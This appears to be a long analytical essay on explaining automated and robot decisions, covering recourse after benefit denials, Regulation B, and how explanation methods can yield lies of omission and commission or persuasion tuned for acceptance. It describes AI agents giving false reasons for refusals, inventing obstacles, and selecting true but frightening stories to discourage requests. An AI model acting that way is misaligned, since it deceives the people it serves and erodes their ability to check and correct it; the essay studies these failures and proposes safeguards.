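Asking three of the small models to tell the person exactly what would need to change made little difference. When the researcher instead gave them a complete list of reasons computed from the rules, their explanations gave recourse 95% of the time on average. Arunkumar V concludes that organisations should build explanations of eligibility decisions from the decision rules. A language model would then only have to put the list into words.

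An explanation can also cite the right facts but recommend the wrong changes. To test this, Arunkumar V extracted the changes that each explanation suggested and reran the rules with exactly those changes. When the three small models were required to recommend changes, following their advice got the request approved only 17% to 21% of the time. In a test of 13 models that addressed the person directly, the advice worked 8% to 56% of the time, although 37% to 95% of the explanations cited facts that could have reversed the decision. The recourse rates above are therefore upper limits on how often the advice would work as written.

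Some people have no recourse. In the three benefit systems, facts that an applicant can't change, such as citizenship, are enough to cause 45% to 86% of the denials with several reasons. For these applicants, an honest explanation would include the fact that nothing they can change will help. The study did not measure whether the models' explanations include this.

The study used six small language models instead of real applicants. After a denial, the models chose which facts they would change. When given only one reason, they chose changes that addressed every reason for the denial in 1% to 4% of trials, compared with 11% to 96% when given all the reasons. People might do better, for example by asking the housing office whether anything else would prevent approval. They might also do worse, because real forms and rules are more complicated than the study's short lists of facts.

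### Explanations designed to be acted on

The survey *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) found no explanations in AI planning that showed people how to get a different result. Excuses came close. They identify changes that would make a desired plan possible, but they don't explain the original decision. Caglar's thesis combines excuses with model reconciliation and calls the result an actionable reconciliation explanation.

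In the thesis's example, a robot leaves a room by door A and takes a long route to its goal. The person expected it to use door B and asks why it didn't. Door B is locked, and the corridor beyond it is dark. The robot can't open locked doors or move in the dark, but the person doesn't know about these limits or that the door is locked.

| Type of reply | What the robot tells the person |
|---|---|
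| Minimal explanation | It can't open locked doors, and door B is locked |
| Excuse | It could have used door B if someone had unlocked it and switched on the corridor lights |
| Actionable explanation | It can't open locked doors or move in the dark, and door B is locked. It could have used door B if someone had unlocked it and switched on the lights |

The locked door and the dark corridor are independent obstacles, like the family's assets and home. A person who heard only the minimal explanation, that the door is locked, might unlock it and find that the robot still takes the long route because the corridor is dark.

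Caglar's explanation consists of a set of model updates, E, and a set of changes to the robot or its surroundings, ζ. They have to meet three conditions:

- After the person learns E, the robot's plan is the best one in their model of the robot.
- If someone then makes the changes in ζ, the plan the person wanted becomes the best one in that model.
- The same changes also make it the best plan in the robot's own model.

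Caglar also requires that the person see no unnecessary changes in ζ, so the explanation has to mention the dark. Someone who knew only about the locked door would think that unlocking it was enough, and the request to switch on the lights would seem pointless.

The same requirement would fix the housing explanation. To qualify, the family has to reduce its assets and stop owning the home. If it knew only the asset rule, giving up the home would seem unnecessary, so the explanation has to include the home rule.

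These explanations can be longer than a minimal explanation and a minimal excuse put together, as in the robot example. They don't exist when no permitted change produces the result the person wants. Someone also has to write the list of permitted changes that the system needs.

Caglar compared the three kinds of reply in a study with 90 participants, who watched videos of a robot arm handling blocks. Each participant saw one kind of reply and rated it after two tasks. The table shows the average ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

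| | Explanation only | Excuse only | Actionable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| They knew how to get the robot to do what they wanted | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| The answer was clear | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.68 |

Participants who saw actionable explanations felt significantly more able to get the result they wanted than either of the other groups. They also found the reply significantly clearer than an excuse alone, but the difference from an explanation alone was not quite significant. Ratings of satisfaction, trust and effort did not differ significantly. Participants did not have to act on what they had learned, so the study did not test whether they could change the robot's behaviour.

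### What the law requires

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders that turn down a credit application to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. A lender can't just cite its internal standards or policies, or tell an applicant that their credit score was too low. A lender that gave a chatbot's explanation, "my guidelines don't allow this," would not meet this standard.

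The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, interprets it as requiring reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. This is close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. That advice makes sense for a reader who could lose track of a long list, but Arunkumar V points out that following it can still leave the applicant without recourse if more than four reasons would each justify a denial.

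A notice can also be vague about what to change. According to the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, which contains sample notices, a lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people could guess the direction in that case, but they still wouldn't know how many more years they needed.

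The CFPB had also issued guidance on how the notice rules apply to lenders that use complex algorithms, including AI. It withdrew that guidance on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list, but this did not change the regulation itself. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but the three changes described in the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination and special lending programmes, not the reasons for a denial.

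European Union data protection law requires organisations to provide meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Arunkumar V cites a 2017 argument by Wachter and colleagues that this requirement doesn't give people a right to have each decision explained. A description of the general logic might have told the family about both housing rules, but not necessarily which ones they had broken.

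### When full disclosure helps an attacker

A system that lists every reason also helps people it is supposed to keep out. Suppose an intruder uses a stolen password to request a company document. If the server replies that the account lacks permission and the laptop is not registered, the intruder learns about two defences. Arunkumar V acknowledges that full disclosure can help someone probe an access-control policy, but thinks the balance favours disclosure in decisions about benefits. An applicant who is told about only one of three problems, fixes it and applies again loses time and money and is still refused.

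The rules in the benefit systems are also public, so a dishonest applicant can read them. A company may keep its security policy secret, and a legitimate employee can usually ask an administrator for help. However, giving one reason at a time is weak protection, because an intruder who can fix each problem and try again will eventually discover them all. The extra attempts do give the company more chances to notice the intruder.

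For eligibility decisions, Arunkumar V recommends that an explanation either name every reason or state that more than one applies. Stating that there are several reasons could also work for systems that need to keep their rules secret. It would tell an intruder little about the remaining defences, but an honest user would know to ask for help before spending time on the one problem they were told about. An administrator could then verify the user's identity and give them the full list.

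## How the same method produces lies

A server that tells a user only that several rules block a request withholds information, but its reply is true. The methods that compute explanations can also produce statements that the agent knows to be false. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) removed the requirements in the definition of an explanation one at a time, which left a method that can make any decision look like the best one.

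### From explanation to persuasion

The original framework requires every update to be true in the agent's model, M<sup>R</sup>, and to move the person's model closer to M<sup>R</sup>. The decision π must be the best one in both M<sup>R</sup> and the person's updated model, M̂.

If the updates move towards an empty model instead, the agent removes facts from the person's model, including some that its own model contains. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this a lie of omission. For example, the Fetch robot's plan looks impossible to someone who knows that the robot must tuck its arm and lower its torso before it moves, but doesn't know that one action does both. Telling the person that one action does both would fix this, but so would falsely telling them that the robot can move with its torso raised. A search that only counts updates would rank these two equally, because each is a single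 update.

If the updates can move towards any model, the agent can also tell lies of commission, which add things that its own model doesn't contain. The boundary between the two kinds of lie depends on how the designer wrote the model. The false claim that a door is blocked removes a fact if the model lists the open doors, and adds one if it lists the blocked doors.

The last step is to drop the requirement that the decision be the best one for the agent. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call the result the persuasion process. It takes only the person's model and the decision, and looks for any M̂ such that

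C(π, M̂) = C\*(M̂).

This is the earlier test for a complete explanation, but M<sup>R</sup> no longer plays any part in it.

| | Where the updates lead | Can they be false? | Must the decision be best for the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Towards the agent's model | No | Yes |
| Lie of omission | Towards an empty model | Yes, by denying facts | Yes |
| Lie of commission | Towards any model | Yes, by inventing facts | Yes |
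| Persuasion process | Towards any model | Yes | No |

The same method can produce a lie that justifies a refusal. The delivery drone's honest explanation needed two updates, the water ban and the low battery. The drone could instead rule out both routes with one false statement, that the battery holds only 6 units, since even the shorter route uses 8. The same lie would also make a refusal look correct if the drone had a full battery and permission to cross the water. The operator could expose the lie by reading the battery gauge.

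### Denying a fact and leaving it out

In everyday usage, a lie of omission means keeping quiet about something. Chakraborti and Kambhampati use the term more narrowly, for a false statement that something does not exist or is not required. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues use it in both senses, once for minimal explanations that rely on a person's false beliefs and once for removing facts from the person's model.

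Unlike a lie, a minimal explanation only leaves things out without saying so, and a person who compares it with the facts will find gaps but no false statements. Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that these omissions can still affect the person's later decisions, which will rest on a picture that is only partly true.

### The robot and the swimming pool

Chakraborti and Kambhampati illustrate these differences with a robot searching a building while its supervisor, Dave, directs it from outside. Dave asks for a photo of the swimming pool. The robot proposes a route through the pump and fan room, which puzzles him because his blueprint shows direct paths from the engine room to the pool. But the blueprint is out of date. Rubble now blocks several places and collapsed walls have opened new paths, so the robot's route is the best one available.

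| What the robot could tell Dave | True? | Updates | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubble blocks two particular places | Yes | 2 | Minimally complete explanation |
| There is no door between the engine room and the pool | No | 1 | Lie of omission |
| Rubble blocks that door | No | 1 | Lie of commission |
| There is a Wumpus (a monster from a classic AI puzzle) in the area | No | 1 | Lie of commission that adds a new kind of object |

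Each reply would make the robot's route the best one in Dave's model, but the shortest reply is a lie, half as long as the shortest true explanation. A search for the shortest reply would therefore return that lie unless the designer had ruled lies out. In general, allowing lies adds options without removing any, so the shortest persuasive message can never be longer than the shortest true explanation.

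The true explanation is also incomplete, because it doesn't mention that a wall beside the pool has collapsed. When Dave learns this later, he asks why the robot didn't come in that way, and the robot has to add that rubble blocks that route too. A different pair of true updates would have prevented the second question.

The lies could do more damage. If Dave believes that rubble blocks the door, he might send a crew to clear it. They would find no rubble there, and the real obstacles would remain. The lie also looks shorter partly because the method counts updates rather than sentences. "Rubble blocks the direct routes" is one true sentence but counts as two updates. A designer who wants brevity could look for true summaries like this before considering false statements.

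The robot could also deceive Dave without sending any message. In another version of the story, its real goal is to sit by the pool. It climbs over the rubble along the path Dave expects, though not for the reason he assumes, so he asks nothing and learns nothing about the obstacles.

### Is lying harder than telling the truth?

Chakraborti and Kambhampati argue that lying takes more computation than finding a true explanation. If the robot's and the person's models differ in d features, a search for a true explanation covers 2<sup>d</sup> models. For lies of commission, they give a limit of 2<sup>r+h</sup> models, where r and h are the numbers of features in the robot's and the person's models.

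Suppose the robot's model has 20 features and the person's model lacks three of them. The search for the truth covers 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 models, while the upper limit on the search for lies is 2<sup>37</sup>, or about 137 billion. That limit counts shared features twice. Counting each feature once gives 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, which is still far more than eight. If the robot can also invent new kinds of objects and actions, the number grows.

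But a larger space doesn't always take longer to search, because a search can stop at the first message that works. Suppose two models differ in 10 features, and the shortest true explanation has two updates. A search that tries shorter explanations first may test 10 single updates and 45 pairs, or 55 explanations in total. If there are 50 possible single updates, true and false, and one of them is a lie that works, a search that allows lies will find it in at most 50 tests.

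Lying can be even easier when the person names a foil. If the agent's plan already works in the person's model, and the foil includes an action that the plan doesn't use, the agent can claim that this action is impossible. Dave expected the robot to go through the door, so the robot needs almost no search to find the lie "the door is blocked."

Complexity theory doesn't settle the question either. Sreedharan and Bercher attribute most of the difficulty of finding the shortest true explanation to checking that no better plan exists in the updated model. A liar who wants to rule out every alternative has to make the same check. Sreedharan and colleagues left the complexity of generating lies to future work.

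*Change the World* (Lin and Bercher, 2021) studies a related problem, how to alter a planning model so that a given plan works. The changes don't have to agree with any true model, much as a liar's don't. The problem is NP-complete for most kinds of change and easier for some. Finding such changes is probably easier than finding the shortest true explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lying, because the plan only has to work, not be the best one.

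A useful lie also has to be believable. Chakraborti and Kambhampati suggest borrowing from story-writing programs, which use a database of related words to generate new actions. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest using language models. These models produce plausible text easily, so inventing a lie is now a much smaller obstacle than it was for a planner in 2019. Keeping a lie consistent with everything the person learns later is still difficult, and the sizes of the search spaces don't measure that difficulty.

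### Does someone have to program the lies?

Chakraborti and Kambhampati also write that deceptive behaviour has to be "explicitly programmed", apart from the silent omissions in minimal explanations. This is a fair description of their planner, which considers false updates only if a designer allows them in the code. But the designer doesn't have to intend any deception. Someone who let the search make any change to the person's model, hoping for shorter explanations, would get lies in the swimming-pool example.

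The claim is much weaker for systems trained on human approval. Suppose people who can't see inside the building rate the robot's replies. They can't tell that "rubble blocks that door" is false, and they may rate it more highly because it is shorter and clearer. Training would then make such replies more likely, even though nobody wrote a rule that permits lying. This resembles the persuasion process because the ratings depend on what people accept, not on the agent's own model.

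Language models sometimes give false reasons that nobody instructed or programmed them to give. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes a simulated office where agents had to keep their users' real reasons confidential. Of the 135 agents pursuing a private preference, 107 gave false or substitute reasons. The experiment doesn't show that approval ratings caused this behavior.

### What people thought of lying for the team

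There may be reasons to want an agent that lies. A lie might help a team work better, save time, or be easier to accept than the truth. Kambhampati gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get them to eat healthily.

In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) asked people on Mechanical Turk about such behaviour. Participants imagined two teammates searching a building for victims after an earthquake. One group of 49 imagined having a human teammate, another of 48 imagined having a robot teammate, and a third of 50 judged a robot's behaviour towards its human teammate. Participants rated three kinds of behaviour on a five-point scale.

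| Behaviour | What one teammate does | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shaping | Falsely reports that an area is already searched and clear | Steers the other teammate elsewhere without a discussion |
| White lie | Says that a door is blocked instead of listing all the rubble | Explains a route more briefly |
| Stigmergy, or influence through the surroundings | Blocks the other's path so that they have to open a locked door | Gets through the door without a key, at the cost of a longer route for the other |

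Participants then rated each behaviour again, on the assumption that the team would replay the events afterwards and the teammate would probably find out.

Most people were either for or against belief shaping, with few in between. The split was similar in all three groups and changed little when the teammate would find out. White lies had more support, with about 60% in favour when the teammate was a robot. When participants heard that the teammate would learn the truth, support disappeared in the other two groups but not in this one. Blocking the path divided people who imagined a human teammate, but about 60% accepted it when the teammate was a robot.

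Across all the questions, people judged a robot that misled a human much as they judged a human who did so. They were about 10 percentage points more tolerant when the robot was the one misled. Designers can learn little from this difference about whether a robot may lie to people. Participants either imagined themselves as the deceiver or judged a robot from the outside, so the survey also didn't measure how they would feel if a robot lied to them.

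In the most popular behaviour, the teammate explained the route with a true statement, that the left and right blocks had no connection in the upper part of the map. The teammate had not used this fact to plan the route. Only 15% of participants who imagined a human teammate objected, and more than half approved. Support was about 10 points higher when a robot gave the explanation and about 20 points higher when a robot received it.

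Such an explanation is true but not strictly faithful, since it didn't produce the decision. In this case it summarised the obstacles that did, so it would not mislead a listener who relied on it. But a lender that rejected an applicant for low income and cited a lack of collateral would also be giving a reason it never used, and would lead the applicant to seek collateral instead of a higher income. The survey doesn't show that people would accept the lender's explanation.

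The paper's samples are also small, with about 50 people in each group. The margin of error is about 14 percentage points for a single question and about 20 for a difference between two groups. Combining the questions helps only partly, because the same people answered all of them. The paper reports no significance tests. One question, about whether it was fine to provide "this untrue information" by blocking the path, was also confusing because that scenario involved no communication.

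The scenarios also told participants that the deception would help the team, which nobody can be sure of in a real search. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports that participants received $1 each and that the positive attitudes hold at least "at the abstract level of the thought experiment". USC Viterbi's *When Bots Do the Negotiating* (2020), a report on negotiation research, quotes researchers who found that people's stated decisions rarely match their actual ones.

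Scimex's *Is it ok for robots to lie?* describes a later survey of 498 participants. In one scenario, a care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's that her late husband will be home soon. Andres Rosero, who led the survey, says in *Digital deception* that such studies provide baseline findings for further experiments to confirm or dispute. The 2019 survey can serve the same purpose. It shows that people disagree about helpful lies and that the prospect of discovery can matter, but it can't show how many people would accept lies from a machine they depend on.

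### Doctors, patients and consent

Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare a lying agent with a doctor who deceives a patient for the patient's good. The Hippocratic *Decorum*, an ancient Greek text on medical conduct, advises doctors to conceal most things from patients, because some get worse after hearing about their condition. The nineteenth-century American physician Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that patients had no more right to the whole truth than to all the medicine in the doctor's bag. An agent with better sensors and more computing power than its teammates might claim a similar right to deceive them.

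The comparison with medicine is limited because patients and doctors both know their relationship is unequal, and they expect it to end with the patient well and independent again. People who work with a machine usually don't expect this. Support for deception in medicine has also fallen considerably among doctors and patients. Chakraborti and Kambhampati set aside lies that hide a doctor's mistakes, but such lies matter for machines too, because a false reason for a refusal could hide an error that the person would otherwise have corrected.

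Deception also undermines consent, since a patient who doesn't know the truth can't properly agree to a treatment. In 1767, an English court held a surgeon liable for rebreaking a patient's leg without consent. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a patient won her case against a surgeon who had not warned her of a 1% to 2% risk of paralysis, and she did not have to prove that she would have refused the operation.

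Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that designers should either avoid deception or get people's consent to it in advance. But if Dave has agreed that the robot may lie to him for the good of the team, he has less reason to believe its reports of rubble, even when they are true. He would need to check explanations he could previously have accepted.

Placebos raise the same difficulty. They can relieve symptoms, but they depend on patients' trust, which declines as people learn that doctors prescribe them. The ethical guidance that Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite therefore limits placebos to rare cases in which the condition responds well to them, the alternatives are ineffective or risky, and the patient has a strong need for a prescription. The philosopher Sissela Bok calls the wider damage from such practices "cumulative harm". If a lie saves Dave a few seconds today but makes him doubt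 the robot's next hundred reports, he may lose much more time than he saved.

The agent may also be wrong about the facts that seem to justify the lie. Sreedharan and colleagues note that a sensor may be faulty or the situation may have changed, and that people may judge a robot more harshly for a lie that goes wrong than for an honest mistake. Honest explanations give the person a chance to notice such errors. If the robot mentions the rubble, Dave can reply that a crew has just cleared it, but he won't know to correct this if the robot invents a missing door instead.

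*Truthful AI* (2021) accepts that some falsehoods are beneficial, including white lies, but points out that an AI system can decline to comment instead. It has to do this consistently, because declining only when the answer was bad would reveal the answer.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati think that deception is hard to justify over repeated dealings unless designers can measure its effect on trust. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) models how a person's trust in a robot changes over time, and a designer could use such a model to weigh lost trust against the benefit of a lie. However, the robot in that paper builds trust early so that it can later act in efficient but puzzling ways. An agent that was also free to lie could use the same model to work out when a lie would lose it little trust. Lying about why it refused a request would often lose it little, because the person would have no outcome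 to compare with the stated reason.

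## How explanations tuned for acceptance become manipulation, and the safeguards

An agent can mislead people without lying. Several true explanations may be equally short, and a designer can train the agent to give whichever one people are most likely to accept. Each explanation then agrees with the agent's model, but the agent has chosen it for its effect on the listener.

The care home's robot, for example, could explain its refusal by telling the resident that it estimates a 1 in 20 chance she will slip on the ice. Suppose it instead tells her that her neighbour Rose slipped on the same path last winter and broke her hip. The story is true, and Rose's fall is one of the records the robot used to make its estimate. But the home has trained the robot to reduce repeated requests, and residents who hear about Rose rarely ask again.

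### Is the story about Rose manipulation?

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, updated March 2026) sorts most accounts into three groups: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure. Three recent accounts differ on whether the robot's message is manipulative.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions, in a way the person doesn't notice and couldn't easily discover. Persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which removes options, are both open. On this account, even a true statement can be manipulative. The story about Rose is manipulative if it works because people give vivid events too much weight and the resident doesn't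 know that this is why the robot tells it.

The philosopher Robert Noggle's "Mistake Account" (2025) defines manipulation by its effect on the person. Manipulation works by causing a mistake, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or a choice against one's own better judgement. If the resident now thinks she would probably fall, the robot has manipulated her. If she used to think the ice was harmless and now has a realistic idea of the danger, it hasn't manipulated her, even if she never learns why it chose the story.

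Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, don't settle on a definition. They ask four questions:

- **Incentive:** did training reward the influence? It did, because the robot scored better when residents stopped asking.
- **Intent:** can we understand the system as planning how its behaviour will serve an objective? This is unclear if the robot has only learned which sentence scores best.
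- **Covertness:** is the person unaware of how the system is trying to influence them? The resident is.
- **Harm:** would the person have been better off without it? The story may have saved her from a broken hip, or it may have kept her indoors all winter for a risk she was willing to take.

The table applies the three accounts to the same message in different circumstances.

| Circumstances | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Carroll and colleagues |
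|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know why the robot chose the story, and now overestimates the risk | Manipulation | Manipulation | Covert and rewarded, with intent and harm uncertain |
| She doesn't know why the robot chose it, but it corrects an underestimate | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Covert and rewarded, but harm is less likely |
| She knows the robot wants to put her off, and it repeats the story until she gives in against her better judgement | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Closer to coercion |

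The last row shows a common objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence. Nagging and guilt trips are usually obvious, yet most people would call them manipulative. Noggle's account covers them only if they work by making people act against their better judgement, and other philosophers may not accept that they do.

Intent is a particular problem for machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries many versions of an app and keeps those that increase some target behaviour. It could end up using methods that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, although neither the algorithm nor its designer intended this. The philosopher Michael Klenk responds by treating manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer disregards whether a method reveals reasons to the other person. This account fits the care home well. Perhaps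 nobody there wanted to frighten residents, but the training rewarded fewer requests regardless of whether residents understood the danger. An auditor could establish this from the training records without deciding what the robot intended.

### A prosecutor who tells only the truth

Someone can steer even a perfectly rational listener with true evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if she thinks a defendant is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which tests to order and which questions to ask an expert, but must report the full result.

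The judge acquits everyone without evidence. If an investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants in every 100. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and 3 in 7 innocent ones.

| Result of the investigation | Guilty defendants | Innocent defendants | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | The judge convicts all 60 |
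| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | The judge acquits all 40 |

When the evidence points to guilt, the defendant is guilty half the time, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 defendants in every 100, although she knows that 70 are innocent. She is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

The only limit rational updating places on the prosecutor is that the judge's beliefs after hearing the evidence must average out to her belief before it. Here, 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. When the share of guilty defendants, p, is below the probability of guilt the judge requires to convict, t, the prosecutor can obtain convictions in p/t of cases. A stricter judge is therefore harder to exploit. If she required 90% certainty, she would convict only 33 defendants in every 100, and 30 of them would be guilty.

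The example assumes that the prosecutor and the judge start with the same beliefs, that neither knows in advance who is guilty, and that the prosecutor can't hide or change a result. It also assumes that the judge reasons perfectly, knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and convicts when the probability of guilt is exactly 50%.

An agent that explains a refusal usually has more freedom than this prosecutor. It already knows the facts when it decides which ones to mention, and the person seldom knows how it decides. If the judge wrongly believed that the prosecutor's test could always tell guilty people from innocent ones, the prosecutor could use a test that everyone fails, truthfully report every failure, and get a conviction each time.

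### Choosing among equally short explanations

The family whose assets and home both disqualified it from public housing shows how an agent could use this freedom. Both rules give true, complete and equally short explanations. Suppose 40 of every 100 families who hear about the asset rule contact the housing office again, compared with 10 of every 100 who hear about the home rule. A system trained to reduce the office's workload would learn to name the home rule. It would tell families nothing false or unnecessary, but for every 100 refusals, 30 more families would give up without asking for help than if it named the asset rule.

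People may also care about some differences between models more than others. Chakraborti and Kambhampati ask whether an agent may exploit such preferences even if the explanation becomes less valid, but they don't answer the question.

An agent has to pick one explanation, but this doesn't justify picking the one that discourages appeals. The opposing argument is that since the agent has to choose something, it may as well choose what people find easiest to accept. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice, make a similar argument. A surgeon has to describe the risk of an operation somehow, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to it if they hear about a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each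 other, but this doesn't entitle one of them to push a rival for a job out of the door.

A designer can remove this incentive by deciding the order of the reasons before measuring how people react to them, or by having the system choose at random. In the housing case, naming both rules would be better.

### What happens when systems optimise for persuasion

Training on human approval can create the same incentive unintentionally. Carroll and colleagues argue that such training may reward an authoritative tone that makes a wrong answer look right. By 2024, researchers had found that it can teach models to convince evaluators that wrong answers are correct.

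*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three later experiments that tested persuasion directly, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. A language model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations.

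Most changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on the share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best, for two open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
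| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training the two open models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Telling one model to make up information, compared with telling it to use facts | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

The system in the second row comes closest to an agent that tunes its explanations for acceptance. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. At each turn, the system chose from at least 12 possible replies the one with the largest predicted change. As in the formal persuasion process, the choice did not depend on whether the reply was true.

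The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further 0.3-point change in opinion. In the most persuasive set-ups, models made an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, and moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points. Across all set-ups, they averaged 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, and moved opinions by 9.4 points. In the one experiment that included a follow-up a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

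Limiting length would therefore make this kind of persuasion harder, an unexpected advantage of minimal explanations. But an agent could still choose its one fact for effect, as the robot does with Rose. The study also concerned political opinions, where people often have no strong reason to resist. Someone who has just been refused housing may be harder to persuade.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied explanations more directly. Their 589 American participants each rated 20 news headlines from "definitely false" to "definitely true", saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change their rating. About half the participants saw only the verdict, while the others also saw a reason for it, which the researchers had generated with GPT-3, an early language model. For each participant,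 about half of the verdicts were wrong.

Wrong verdicts changed people's beliefs more when they came with a reason, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Neither scoring well on a test of careful thinking nor trusting AI less reliably protected people. Explanations that didn't logically support the verdict were less convincing, so checking whether a reason supports its conclusion may offer some protection. The researchers selected the most suitable of GPT-3's explanations, so the results show what a deliberate deceiver could achieve rather than the effect of a model's ordinary mistakes.

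More recent evidence is consistent with this. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 205 participants trusted wrong answers with misleading explanations almost as much as correct answers with ordinary ones.

However, models can persuade people without making false claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, and telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing. Training on persuasive conversations made models more accurate without making them less persuasive. Models' ability to supply relevant facts could also help correct false beliefs. Danry and colleagues cite earlier research in which honest explanations helped people judge whether information was true and reduced overreliance on AI systems. It therefore matters whether developers reward accuracy as well as acceptance.

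### Five safeguards

Some safeguards work well against invented reasons but do little about true reasons that an agent chooses for their effect.

| Safeguard | Does it stop a false reason? | Does it stop a true reason chosen to discourage people? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only updates that agree with the agent's model | Yes, if that model is accurate | No | Guaranteed for planners, but not for language models |
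| Say that other differences exist | No | Partly | Indirect |
| Let the person choose the foil | No | Partly | User studies with honest systems |
| Have an outsider check the explanation | Often | Only if the outsider can see the alternatives | Large-scale tests of factual accuracy |
| Score what the person can then predict | Often | Often | Tests with people and models, but not on refusals |

Requiring explanations to agree with the agent's model rules out the lies that the persuasion process allows, but the story about Rose would still pass. A designer could also get around the requirement by changing the model instead of the explanation. For example, the care home could enter a non-existent insurance rule in the robot's model, and the robot could then cite it. Language models have no explicit model of the task to check explanations against.

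**Saying that other differences exist.** The robot could add that it had other reasons for refusing. Its influence would then be less hidden, because the resident would know that it had selected what to tell her and could ask for the rest. Arunkumar V recommends such a notice for eligibility decisions, but the study's results on giving every reason don't show whether people would act on a notice. A company could also attach the same notice to every refusal until people stopped reading it. Stating how many other reasons would each justify the refusal would be more informative, and an auditor could check the number. Awareness still has limits, since the judge knew exactly how the prosecutor had designed the investigation and still convicted 30 innocent people in every 100 defendants.

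**Letting the person choose the foil.** The resident could ask why the robot won't take her along the covered walkway instead, and the story about Rose wouldn't explain that. Follow-up questions helped people in Vasileiou and colleagues' study of a home robot, but that robot answered honestly, so the study doesn't show whether questions protect people from an agent that chooses its explanations to win them over.

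People can also ask only about alternatives that occur to them. Some systems, such as Fouilhé and colleagues' planning assistant, suggest questions, but a designer could train such a system to suggest the ones it can answer most favourably. An answer about one alternative may also leave more false beliefs in place than a complete explanation would.

**Outside checking.** Software can check factual claims in large numbers. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the software's accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. But a checker that examines one claim at a time would approve the story about Rose. To detect selection, it would need to see the other true explanations the robot could have given and test whether the robot tends to choose the ones that reduce requests.

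Companies may not let outsiders examine their systems. Carroll and colleagues note that researchers can rarely study the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media, and that companies have little reason to help because evidence of manipulation would damage their reputation. An agent trained to satisfy a particular checker could also learn which errors that checker misses.

Human checkers make mistakes too. An earlier version of the headline study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), also tested trivia. It lists the sample item "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so that explanation was correct. The error remained even though the study's procedure called for each researcher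 to confirm the facts independently.

The care home could test the robot's explanations by asking residents to predict what it would do in other situations. For example, the robot would take them out if staff had gritted the path, because the chance of a fall would then be only 1 in 200. A resident who knew that the robot had refused because of the ice could predict this, but one who had heard only about Rose's broken hip might expect another refusal. The story about Rose would therefore score badly on this test, although it would score well if the home counted how often residents repeated their requests.

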